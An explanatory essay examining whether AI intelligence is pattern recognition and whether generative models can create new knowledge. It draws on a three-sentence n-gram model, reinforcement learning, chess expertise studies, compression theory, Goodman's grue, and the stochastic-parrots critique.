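# Pattern recognition as an account of machine intelligence, and whether learned patterns can yield new knowledge

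## What the claim says and what "new knowledge" can mean

Pattern recognition means responding to a new case based on its likeness to regularities learned from earlier ones. Doctors do this when they identify a disease from a rash, and so do spam filters. Psychologists and computer scientists have used the term for decades, and since ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022 it has also featured in a popular argument about what machines can do. Chatbots run on generative models, programs that learn a probability distribution over texts, images or other data and can draw new samples from it. The argument is over whether these programs can produce anything new, since hardly anyone involved denies that they pick up patterns.

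Harper's *I Downloaded the AI Murder Code* presents two opposing views. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted on Joe Rogan's podcast that AI would probably be producing 90 per cent of the world's knowledge within about three years. The journalist Heidi Moore answered that AI cannot create knowledge and "can only mix information that has already been found". Both speak as if "knowledge" had one obvious meaning, but much of the disagreement depends on which meaning they have in mind.

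### The argument in premises

The optimistic argument usually travels in pieces. Assembled, it runs like this:

1. Intelligence is pattern recognition.
2. Generative models recognise patterns.
3. So generative models are intelligent.
4. Intelligence creates new knowledge.
5. So generative models create new knowledge.

Line 1 has serious defenders, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the education researcher Stephen Downes, who thinks that "all human intelligence is based on pattern recognition". But line 3 does not follow from this, because intelligence could be based on pattern recognition and still require something more, as bread requires more than flour. Line 3 follows only if recognising patterns is enough to make something intelligent, in which case a machine that reads handwritten postcodes is intelligent too. Some people accept that, but line 4 then becomes implausible, because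 no postcode reader has ever added to human knowledge.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas give a more careful version of line 1. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), they call pattern matching "a key ingredient" of "real" intelligence, not an alternative to it. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a model as a mere pattern matcher. But it leaves open what else intelligence requires, so it cannot support line 3 by itself.

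Line 4, which people seldom state, has its own problem, since plenty of intelligent people never discover anything. In *repetition vs intelligence* (Egan and Rovira, 2025), an exchange on a digital humanities mailing list, Gabriel Egan objects that if intelligence required saying something truly new, most human beings would not count as intelligent. Discovery may also require things that intelligence does not supply, such as a telescope or a laboratory. So a reader can accept that models are intelligent without accepting that they create knowledge.

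Critics use line 2 to argue the opposite. They add that the patterns come from text people wrote, and conclude that the output can only rearrange that text. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) describes the outputs of systems like ChatGPT as "statistically recombined from the input texts". This argument also has a gap, because a rearrangement of old words may be a sentence nobody has written, and that sentence may be true. Judging how wide either gap is requires some knowledge of what a model does when it learns and when it writes.

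### A model of three sentences

A pattern here is a regularity in data that lets someone predict or describe the data better than chance. In English, for example, "do" often comes before "not". A language model is a program that captures such regularities by assigning a probability to each word that might come next, given any stretch of text.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of a standard textbook, build a tiny one from three sentences borrowed from Dr. Seuss:

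- I am Sam
- Sam I am
- I do not like green eggs and ham

Their model predicts each word from only the word before it, using counts from its training sentences. "I" occurs three times in those sentences, followed twice by "am" and once by "do", so after "I" the model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 and "do" a probability of 1/3. It treats the markers for the beginning and end of a sentence as words, and the whole model fits in a small table.

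| Previous word | What can come next |
|---|---|
| (start) | I 2/3, Sam 1/3 |
| I | am 2/3, do 1/3 |
| am | Sam 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| Sam | I 1/2, (end) 1/2 |
| do, not, like, green, eggs, and | the one word that followed it, 1 |
| ham | (end) 1 |

The program uses the same table to predict text and to generate it. To generate text, it picks a first word at random according to the probabilities in the "start" row, then picks each following word the same way from the row for the word before it, until it picks an end marker.

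Suppose the model draws "Sam", then "I", then "do". The table allows only one continuation from there, so the model prints "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham". That sentence is not among the three, but its probability is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/18, the same as that of "Sam I am", which is one of the three.

The model often produces new sentences. The three training sentences have probabilities of 1/9, 1/18 and 2/9, which add up to 7/18, so the other 11/18 of the sentences it prints, about 61 per cent, are ones it never saw. Most of these are scraps like "I am" and "Sam". The result still matters because the training was pure imitation. The counts make the three training sentences as probable as a table that looks back one word can make them, yet most of the sentences the program prints are not among those three.

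Imitation can become copying, though. Jurafsky and Martin also train a model on the works of Shakespeare, about 885,000 words, to predict each word from the previous three. One of its outputs is "It cannot be but so", which appears in *King John*. The data is too small for a three-word context, so only a handful of continuations of "It cannot be" exist in it. Reproducing stored examples in this way is memorisation, which differs from applying a regularity to unseen cases. How much a model does of each depends on the amount of data and how the model represents it.

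Large language models perform the same task with a neural network instead of a table. The network is a long chain of arithmetic governed by billions of adjustable numbers, and it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a context of thousands of tokens. Training compares the network's predictions on real text with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the numbers to make those tokens slightly more probable. Jurafsky and Martin stress that this prediction task is enough for the network to learn an enormous amount about language.

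### Imitation, and trial with feedback

After this first stage, a network is called a "base model", and all it does is continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009, as a web page might. Tülu 3, a model that has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops.

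Part of that further training is more imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on well-written pairs of questions and answers with the same next-token objective. The rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring attempts more probable. The score may come from a second network that has learned which of two answers people prefer, or from a mechanical check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. In the university lecture *Post-training*, Mueller and Gao (2026) say that reinforcement learning involves learning from experience rather than from copying training data.

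The three-sentence model can show the difference. Suppose a checker gives one point to any sentence that contains both "Sam" and "ham", and nothing to the rest. No training sentence earns the point, but by the probabilities in the table, one output in nine does. If two of sixteen attempts succeed, a common method called GRPO grades each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The two successes get about +2.6 and the fourteen failures about −0.4. Training then makes "Sam" more likely as an opening word and "do" more likely after "I". After enough repetition, the model can end up printing only sentences that contain both "Sam" and "ham".

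In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) applied this method to a base model that had seen no worked demonstrations of reasoning after its first stage. The model made sixteen attempts at each question, and the reward depended on a correct final answer and a required layout, not on how the model reached the answer. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The company avoided demonstrations because, it argues, a model that copies human reasoning is "inherently capped by the human-provided exemplars".

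The common remark that a chatbot only learns to imitate text is out of date as a description of training, but it is still partly right, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model sometimes does already. If the three-sentence model had never put "do" after "I", it would never have been rewarded for a sentence about Sam and ham. Lambert long described later training as mostly drawing out abilities that the base model has. He now thinks that view holds mainly for light training recipes, as developers of the strongest models spend a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning. For DeepSeek-R1 the share was about 5 per cent.

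### What counts as knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. To know that Toronto is the capital of Ontario, a person must believe it, it must be true, and the person must have good grounds for believing it. Philosophers dispute this definition because a belief can meet it by luck. Thagard (2026), in *AI Boom or Doom?*, gives the example of someone who sees a blue car parked in the street before another blue car silently takes its place. The person's belief that a blue car is there is still justified and true, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

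Each condition raises a question about models, and people argue most over belief. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that language models have no beliefs but that their outputs work as knowledge claims, so a reader can ask whether the evidence behind any output warrants its confident tone. Thagard, a philosopher who has built computer models of thinking since the 1980s, argues that language models do possess knowledge. He thinks the traditional definition is too narrow because it ties knowledge to sentence-like beliefs, which brains do not contain either. The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of whether AI creates knowledge, because if a model prints a true statement with good grounds and a person reads and accepts it, the reader holds the belief.

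Justification is harder to grant. *The Polite Liar* compares two outputs, one stating the capital of France and the other saying that a package will arrive on Tuesday, when the model has no access to the tracking data. Even if the package does arrive on Tuesday, the statement is unjustified. The three-sentence model is always in this position. With a comma after "Sam", its new sentence tells Sam that someone does not like green eggs and ham, but the probability of 1/18 measures the sentence's likeness to three training sentences and is not evidence that anyone dislikes the food.

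Grounds for believing a machine's output can come from outside, when the output cites sources or passes a check. They can also come from the machine's track record, if a high enough ratio of truths to falsehoods counts as justification. Thagard finds 3 per cent falsehoods tolerable and 20 per cent too many. He notes that the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who developed this reliability theory, never set a cutoff.

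"New knowledge" can mean three things. A **new output** is a text, image or other object that nobody has produced before, whether or not it is true or useful. A **new result** is a true and justified answer that nobody had before, stated in existing concepts. A **new concept** is an idea absent from the training data that allows questions or explanations the old vocabulary could not express.

Generative models constantly produce new outputs, as the three-sentence model does, but this does little to show that they can produce new knowledge. In *Was Einstein Just Autocomplete?*, Audrius Berzanskis argues from physics that a large nonlinear system with randomness in it will produce arrangements that never appeared in its training text, but that these are not necessarily true. A new result also requires some way to pick out the true arrangements.

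Forming a new concept requires still more. The three-sentence model has only ten words. It can print that someone does not like ham, but no sequence of those words can ask whether the reason is an allergy. Large models do not have this limit, since they build words from smaller pieces and can spell out a word that no one has ever used. Whether they can use such a word to express a useful new concept is a separate question.

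What counts as new also depends on how ignorant the observer is, as James Rovira remarks in the mailing-list exchange with Egan. "Sam I do not like green eggs and ham" was new to the model but will surprise no one who has read Dr. Seuss. The reverse happens every day when a chatbot tells its user something that is common in its training data but new to the user. A model could also prove a theorem that was missing from its data but that mathematicians have known for a century. That would teach us a good deal about the model but add nothing to mathematics. Huang's forecast and Moore's denial only make sense if they are about what is new to humanity, so most people's daily experience of learning something new from a chatbot is not evidence about either.

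### Half a billion avocado toasts

Even "new to humanity" can be a very easy standard to meet. In the blog post *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley (2025) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a rough estimate of how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington, D.C., restaurant prices, would equal the cost of renovating the city's Union Station. The answer was roughly half a billion.

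He then checks the estimate against each part of the definition. It is justified, because it cites sources and he can inspect every premise. It appears to be true, and he believes it. It is also new, since probably nobody had held that belief before. He points out that two web searches, one for the renovation and one for the toast, would have worked as well, and concludes that new knowledge is easy to make and that it is absurd to deny that AI can make it.

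He is right by the definition he uses, and a pocket calculator strengthens his case. If someone multiplies two random twenty-digit numbers on a calculator with enough digits, the product is almost certainly one that no one has ever known, because there are nearly 10^40 such pairs. The person reads the display and now knows it. Anyone who says flatly that computers cannot produce new knowledge has to explain why this doesn't count.

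But the calculator is also a problem for the optimists. If a calculator creates new knowledge, then line 5 of the popular argument is true whether or not the lines about intelligence are. That makes the conclusion too weak to be interesting, because people who cite Huang's 90 per cent mean more than that computers will do a lot of division.

Masley thinks that when people deny that AI can produce new knowledge, "they mean new concepts". He has some sympathy with that view. He finds it hard to imagine one of today's models inventing negative numbers if its training data contained no hint of them, because training rewards a model for using existing human concepts and penalizes it for departing from them. He therefore suspects that such models may never reach full human intelligence, even while they combine existing concepts into huge amounts of new knowledge.

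The diagnosis surely fits many disputants, but it does not quite fit Moore, who also made a complaint about facts, that AI "cannot find new information". The toast example does not answer this complaint, because people estimated the cost of the renovation and set the price of the toast, and Claude divided one by the other. Moore seems to deny that a model can add anything not already contained in what people fed into it.

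Applied strictly, however, that objection rules out more than she would want. A proof of a conjecture that has been open for a century also follows from axioms and theorems that people already had. If following from known premises disqualified a result, most of mathematics would never have counted as new. The toast count is trivial because it takes one division and nobody needed it, but a result can be hard to reach and badly needed without containing a new concept. Masley's two categories, cheap knowledge and radical concepts, leave almost no room for such results, although most working scientists spend their careers on them.

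His account of training describes the imitation stage well, but it also needs amending to cover training that rewards correct answers. That reward does not depend on whether a human would have reached the answer the same way, so it does not penalize departures from human methods as imitation does. Yet people usually choose the problems and write the checkers in terms they already understand, and the model gets no reward for raising a question nobody has thought to ask. Whether this is a barrier to new concepts or only a feature of current practice is still disputed.

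On one view, models create knowledge, because in learning the patterns in what people know, they also learn how to extend those patterns. On a second view, which gave rise to the phrase "stochastic parrots", models only imitate and recombine what people wrote, and any apparent knowledge in the output comes from the people who wrote the training text or from those who interpret and check the result. On a third, close to Masley's, models find new results, including difficult ones, but state them in human concepts.

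## The case that intelligence is pattern recognition

The idea that intelligence is pattern recognition is decades older than chatbots, and its strongest version is about people as much as machines. On this view, hardly anyone works out answers from first principles. When a person meets a new case, it fits some regularity they learned earlier, and the associated response comes to mind. If the person has learned many regularities and the fit is good, other people call the result judgement or insight. A machine that had learned enough regularities would deserve the same words.

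### Letters, chess and intuition

In *Pandemonium* (1959), Oliver Selfridge, one of the first AI researchers, proposed an early pattern recogniser made of many small parts, which he called demons. The demons work at the same time and almost independently, partly because this makes the system easier to modify than a machine whose parts all interact. To read a handwritten letter, one group of demons detects features such as a long straight line, a curve or a short slanting stroke, and each sends a stronger signal the more clearly its feature is present. A second group has one demon per letter, which adds up the signals for that letter's features. A final demon selects the letter with the highest total.

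Suppose the signals from a scrawled R are 0.9 for the straight line, 0.8 for the curve and 0.6 for the slanting stroke. The total for R is 2.3 and the total for P, which has no slanting stroke, is 1.7, so the machine identifies the letter as R. Because the margin is small, a machine with this design should easily confuse R and P. People who see letters only briefly also tend to mix up those that share features. Training can widen the margin by giving the slanting stroke a weight of −1 in the total for P, which lowers that total to 1.1. Modern neural networks also stack weighted sums in layers, but their training finds the features as well as the weights.

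In the early 1960s, researchers saw pattern recognition as one branch of artificial intelligence. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) listed it alongside search, learning, planning and induction as the field's main problems. Evidence that it might matter more came from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, yet can rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

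In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. They took positions with 24 to 26 pieces from published games, showed each for five seconds and asked the players to set it up again on an empty board. On the first try the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. They then scattered the same pieces at random, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

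So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon argued that the master stored the board in familiar groups, or "chunks", which they separated wherever the master paused for more than two seconds between pieces. Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 fell into three stock types: chains of pawns, castled kings and clusters of pieces of one colour. In a further test with nine positions, the master recognised the game in four cases but did hardly better on those (83 per cent of pieces correct) than on the rest (79 per cent). The master was therefore applying familiar patterns to new positions rather than recalling whole games.

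The 1973 study had only three players, and its finding that skill gives no advantage on random boards did not hold up. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, gathered 13 comparisons from the literature and found that the strongest players recalled more than the weakest on random boards in all but the 1973 study. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 points on the Elo rating scale, compared with about five on positions from real games. It fits the theory, because someone who has stored tens of thousands of patterns should occasionally find a familiar one on a random board by chance. A computer simulation that had learned chunks from real games showed the same small advantage.

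In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Herbert Simon extends the lesson from chess to expertise in general. He imagines an expert cook who immediately says how long a dish should stay in the oven, and adds that she has no rules for this, only experience. In Simon's account, a cue in the situation has given her access to something in memory, but she cannot report how, just as people cannot list the features by which they recognize a friend's face. He concludes that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

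Simon did not think recognition was all there is to expertise. A chess master who plays many weak opponents at once moves almost entirely by recognition, while in a tournament the same master analyses ahead and plays somewhat better. The psychologist Dennis Holding accused the chunk theory of ignoring this kind of look-ahead. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, replied that the two work together. The player imagines a move, the imagined board sets off recognition again, and this suggests the next move to consider. It is a good reply to Holding, but it also means that something besides recognition has to update the imagined board and keep the loop going. (Models that reason step by step run a similar loop.)

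Kurzweil went further in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*. He estimates that the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, contains about 300 million pattern recognisers arranged in a hierarchy. Low ones respond to strokes, higher ones to letters, and still higher ones to words. Signals also travel downwards. If a reader has made out "appl" and the last letter is smudged, the recogniser for "apple" makes the recogniser for "e" more likely to respond. Kurzweil thinks nearly all thought works this way. The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that recognition belongs to perception, and that calculating, imagining and feeling pain are different things. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out that machines built on similar lines had often performed poorly.

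Marcus's objection soon looked weak, since layered recognisers became the standard approach to speech, vision and language within a few years. Kurzweil deserves only part of the credit, because he had little faith in neural networks and expected other statistical methods to succeed. His plan for an artificial mind also included a separate module to look for contradictions among the stored patterns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognition is enough.

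### Patterns as short descriptions

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist and neural-network pioneer, defines finding a pattern in data as finding a description shorter than the data itself. In his account, a learner makes a discovery when it can suddenly describe what it has observed in fewer bits than before, and the number of bits saved measures the size of the discovery.

For example, suppose a ball drops down a tall airless shaft, and an instrument records how far it has fallen after each of 1,000 equal ticks. If the unit is the distance covered in the first tick, the readings are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on up to 1,000,000.

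| What the learner has noticed | What it has to store | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 numbers of 20 bits each | 20,000 |
| The gaps between readings are small | The first reading and 999 gaps of 11 bits each | about 11,000 |
| Each reading is the square of its tick | A program of about 30 characters | about 240 |

The last row uses Galileo's law of falling bodies, which saves nearly 10,800 bits over the row before. Unlike mere storage, the short program also predicts reading 1,001, which is not in the data. This ability to predict is the main reason to connect compression with intelligence and not just with saving disk space.

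Real instruments make errors. If each of 1,000 readings is off by a random amount that takes 3 bits to record, the learner needs another 3,000 bits, and no method can avoid them. Most possible data can't be shortened much either, so patterns are rare under this definition. Because there are so few short descriptions, fewer than one string of bits in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

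Language models fit the account because prediction and compression are nearly the same task. Standard coding methods use about log₂(1/p) bits for an item to which a model gives probability p. The three Dr. Seuss sentences contain 17 items, counting the end markers. They take about 59 bits if each item is one of 11 equally likely choices, but only 9.5 with the probabilities in the word table. Writing down the table's fifteen entries takes at least 52 bits, even without the probabilities, so the table and sentences together take more than the original 59. A learner might as well memorise three sentences, but with a few thousand of the same kind, the table would save many times the bits needed to write it down.

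Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that language is a compression scheme that many generations have worked on. Few people could invent number words, but everyone who learns a language with number words picks them up easily, and people without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities even if they live among others who count. They argue that a strong enough learner that has to predict text therefore ends up with "a compressed model of the world". This plausibly explains how a program could learn about more than word order from text alone, though they argue for it without measuring it.

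The definition has a practical limit because mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every string. What counts as a pattern for a learner therefore depends on how much computing it can do. A measure called epiplexity makes this idea precise.

### Reading nonsense

The best recent demonstration of what pattern matching can do comes from Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas. They replace most or all of the content words in an ordinary passage, such as nouns and verbs, with invented strings. They keep the word order, small words such as "the" and "in", endings such as "-ing" and "-ed", and any digits. "He dragged a second chair" becomes "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". They then ask a language model to turn the passage back into English. The disguised sentence could mean almost anything on its own, but when it appeared within a paragraph from an unpublished text, disguised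 in the same way, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair".

A model might have met a published passage in training, so the researchers also used texts that were too new for that. One was a sports article about an American football trade, which they tested on the day that ESPN posted it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received phrases such as "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" and correctly produced 88 receptions for 884 yards. Other parts came out less well:

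| Original | Gemini's version |
|---|---|
| Steelers, Dolphins | Giants, Eagles |
| one-year extension for $12 million | one-year deal for $12 million |
| underpaid on his old contract | put on waivers |
| seven years of relative mediocrity | earlier seasons of steady growth |

The last row contains the worst mistake, because it reverses the writer's point that one good season should not make anyone forget the poor ones. The mistakes are also evidence that the model had not found the article, because if it had, it would have named the Steelers.

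Another test used a Reddit post by someone who had bought *ontbijtspek*, a Dutch bacon, from a shelf of sandwich meats, tried some, and then worried about whether it was safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 turned this into a post about the flavouring MSG in a Chinese grocery in the United States. It got nearly every detail wrong but kept the situation, in which a couple buys something unfamiliar, tastes it at home, reads the label, and cannot find a clear answer about whether it is safe. When the researchers replaced just the nonsense phrase "the Splud" with "the Netherlands", most of the other words moved closer to the original too. The new version was about smoked beef from the sandwich-meat shelf of a Dutch supermarket, and the writer had searched in English and Dutch, as in the original.

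Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word in a passage about American law with the word BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro still recognised that the passage concerned federal law overriding state law, though its example was about warnings on cigarette packets and the original's was about labels on hearing aids. It also named the right state, Massachusetts. However, it may have seen the passage in training, since it came from a published paper, or guessed Massachusetts because of the state's well-known history of litigation over tobacco.

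These results are hard to explain if a model just stores texts and plays them back. The model had no earlier uses of the invented words to copy, so it must have relied on abstract patterns that remain when nearly all the vocabulary is replaced. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare this to how people use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. They think people do worse than models on the nonsense passages, but they do not yet know why.

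The paper gives only a handful of worked examples and a rough similarity score for 150 other passages, and leaves the full results for later. The digits and small words that stayed in place also carry a lot of information ("88" and "884" strongly suggest American football). More importantly for the question of new knowledge, a person had already written down the meaning that each model recovered, so even an accurate translation, though a new output, is not a new result. The errors also lean towards the typical, as when an ordinary question about MSG replaces an odd one about Dutch bacon. Guessing the typical answer is sensible for most purposes, but discoveries often consist of finding out that it is wrong.

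The nonsense passages still use English grammar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) presents evidence from tasks that remove this support, in which the model must translate between two invented languages using descriptions of them. The verb ending "-qw" marks the past in one language and the future in the other, so a translator that relied on resemblance would copy the ending and get the tense wrong. To translate correctly, a model has to apply a rule it has only just read.

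### Could the claim be false?

A defender of the thesis can say that applying a stated rule is pattern recognition too, because the model has seen many rules and many people applying them. This answer is always available, which makes it suspect. Diau, in *Rethinking Intelligence*, argues that language, planning, causal reasoning and social judgement all consist of matching new situations to stored ones. On this account, intuition and creativity are successful matches and stereotyping is a bad one. But if both good and bad thinking confirm the thesis, it is hard to imagine what would count against it. If any regularity counts as a pattern, a thermostat recognises patterns too, and we learn nothing about intelligence from the thesis.

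If pattern recognition is defined strictly, as responding to a new case by its likeness to earlier ones, then some processes are clearly something else. A calculator adds 3 and 5 by the same procedure as 5 and 3, and works just as well on numbers that nobody has ever added. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas contrast this with how people think. Nearly all the adults they tested could say what makes a number even, yet many took numbers like 798 to be odd, and when choosing triangles people left out the ones with unequal sides. People would make both mistakes if they judged by likeness instead of applying the definition. The chess theory could also have been proved wrong, because it implied that a master's advantage would shrink on a random board. When this was tested, the advantage nearly vanished.

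The strict version can be tested, then, but it is probably false as an account of all intelligence. Diau claims that in fields from chess to physics, snap judgements often outperform slow deliberation. Simon's chess master is a counterexample, because the master plays better with time to analyse. That time helps a little in chess and much more in mathematics, where a proof that resembles valid proofs but fails at one step is invalid.

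Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas reply that people manage formal reasoning by supporting a pattern-matching brain with tools such as numerals, algebraic notation and diagrams, which turn a hard problem into a series of easy recognitions. People may well do long division this way, but the result then depends partly on the rules of long division, which do not work by similarity. So the defensible claim is still their modest one, that pattern matching is a key ingredient.

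### Which pattern?

Even if intelligence required only pattern recognition, a further problem would remain. Any set of data fits many regularities, and these lead to different predictions about the next case.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the same evidence can fit patterns that lead to different predictions. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, one dug up in 2031 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue.

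Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition contains a date, since which words need a date depends on which words you start with. Suppose someone grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before 2030, otherwise green). To explain "green" to that person, you would have to say "grue if examined before 2030, otherwise bleen", which contains a date. The length of a description also depends on the language. For the falling ball, "print the squares" is shorter than "print the squares up to tick 1,000 and then zeros", but only in a programming language that has no special command for the second. Changing the language alters the length of a shortest description by no more than the length of a translation program, so the choice matters little for large amounts of data, but it can determine a prediction about a single emerald.

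Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem is a related result about likeness. A large swan, a small swan and a duckling can form eight groups, including the empty one, and any property, however strange, picks out one of these groups. The two swans are together in two of them, the group of both swans and the group of all three. The large swan and the duckling are also together in two, the group of those two and the group of all three. So if every property counts equally, a swan is no more like another swan than it is like a duckling. Some things are more alike than others only if some properties, such as "has white feathers", count for more than others, such as "is either the large swan or the duckling".

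The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s, apply the same idea to learning. Suppose a learner sees that a lamp with two switches is off when both are down and on when either one is up by itself, and must guess what happens when both are up. "On if at least one switch is up" fits all three observations, and so does "on if exactly one is up", which is how the lights on many staircases work. Of the 16 possible rules for the four switch settings, only these two fit what the learner has seen, and any guess about the fourth setting is right under one and wrong under the other. In general, if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners do equally well on average on cases they have not seen, which for yes-or-no questions is no better than flipping a coin.

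The reply to all three results is that the world has regularities. Electricians do not wire houses at random, and someone who has lived in a few will guess correctly about the staircase. A learner succeeds because it starts with preferences that suit its surroundings. This is as true of people as of machines, so none of these results can show that machines merely find patterns while people do something better. But they do show that "intelligence is pattern recognition" is an incomplete account, because it does not explain where the right preferences come from.

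Goodman thought people project "green" because they have projected it successfully many times before. A language model gets some of its preferences from the design of the network and the way training adjusts it. It gets many others from its training text, in which people outside philosophy write "green" and never "grue", so it inherits the words that have worked. This helps greatly on problems that suit those words, but may hinder the model on problems that need new ones.

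A preference for finding order can also lead to mistakes when there is none. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that people suppose more order in the world than they find, and Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) took the title of *The Idola Tribus of AI* from him. They gave five language models 724 short series of whole numbers and asked each model to explain the regularity in one sentence. All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. The researchers also included 100 series of random numbers, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49, and for these they accepted either an explanation that fitted or the answer that the series was random. In a second run, they told the models that this answer was allowed.

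| Model | Success on random series | Success when told that "random" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The wrong explanations from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, tarot cards, football players and telephone country codes. The wording of the question is part of the problem, because asking for an explanation of "the regularity" implies that there is one, and many people would look for one too. The second run supports this reading for every model except Gemini. All five models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

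Some of the explanations for random series did fit. This is unsurprising, because some polynomial of degree at most four passes through any five points in a series, so there is always a rule that fits. But that polynomial needs five coefficients to reproduce five numbers, so it saves nothing and does not count as a pattern by the compression standard.

The researchers used o3 to grade the answers, including its own. In the first run, o3 called 28 of the 100 random series random and offered a regularity for the other 72. As grader, it accepted only 24 of those 72 regularities. The grading is imperfect, but the same network appears to have often been able to tell a false pattern from a real one when checking answers, while still producing false patterns when asked to explain a series.

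## The case that learned patterns only imitate and recombine

Someone can agree that pattern matching is a key part of intelligence and still think that a language model adds nothing to what people already know. Critics who hold this view argue that models process words but not their meanings, that they pass on what people have already worked out, that prediction relies on the past, and that the human user does the real thinking. These arguments often appear together in one article, which makes the article hard to assess because a good answer to one may not answer the others.

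### Form without meaning

In a 2020 paper, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen anything the messages are about. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argued that meaning connects words to things outside language, so a system that learns only from words cannot learn meaning.

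A year later Bender and three co-authors, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, gave this idea its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that a language model strings together sequences of words according to probabilities ("stochastic" means involving chance), "without any reference to meaning". Most of the paper is about other matters, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in text from the web. It came out more than a year before ChatGPT, when the leading models had learned almost purely by imitation. Bender had not softened her view by *The AI Con* (2025), in which she and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines".

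Calling a model a "stochastic parrot" doesn't quite deny that it can produce anything new, since a parrot that strings words together by chance will keep producing new outputs. Bender denies that these outputs mean anything until a reader interprets them, but mathematicians can learn a new theorem from a valid proof whether or not the model that produced it understood it.

In the octopus story, the octopus fails to give useful replies when the bear arrives, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. A defender of the story can reply that the web, unlike the cable, contains plenty of text about both. That is true, but it means that text carries more information about the world than the story allowed for. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether to call what a model learns from text "meaning".

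Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, try to derive a firmer limit on models' output from how they work. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network in which each point is a token and weighted arrows connect the points. The model chooses each step using probabilities that depend on the text so far. Nothing in the network marks a step as true, so true and false sentences are both just paths through it. They conclude that the process "optimizes for distributional fit, not for correctness", and that making the model larger will not change this.

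But a calculator that prints its answers one digit at a time also follows a path through a network of symbols with no point marked "true". After "12 × 12 =" it prints 1 with probability 1, then 4, then 4, and then it stops. Every answer is right because an engineer set the probabilities that way. Any process that writes one symbol after another fits this description, including a mathematician at a blackboard, so the description doesn't determine whether the paths lead to truths. That depends on where the probabilities come from. If they come only from imitation, they favour truth only as far as the writers of the training text did, and the worry is fair. Rewarding correct answers moves the probabilities towards correct answers, at least where someone can check them.

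Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make predictions that don't depend on the walk. For example, they think a model reading a transcript may mistake "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark, which anyone with a chatbot can test.

### A blurry copy of the web

In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three 14.13. To save memory, the photocopier stored only one image for patches that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same patch. Chiang thought ChatGPT similarly kept the gist of the web's text and filled the gaps with plausible material, which makes its errors hard to notice.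 It also rephrased the text because it could not reproduce it exactly, he argued, and readers took the rephrasing for understanding.

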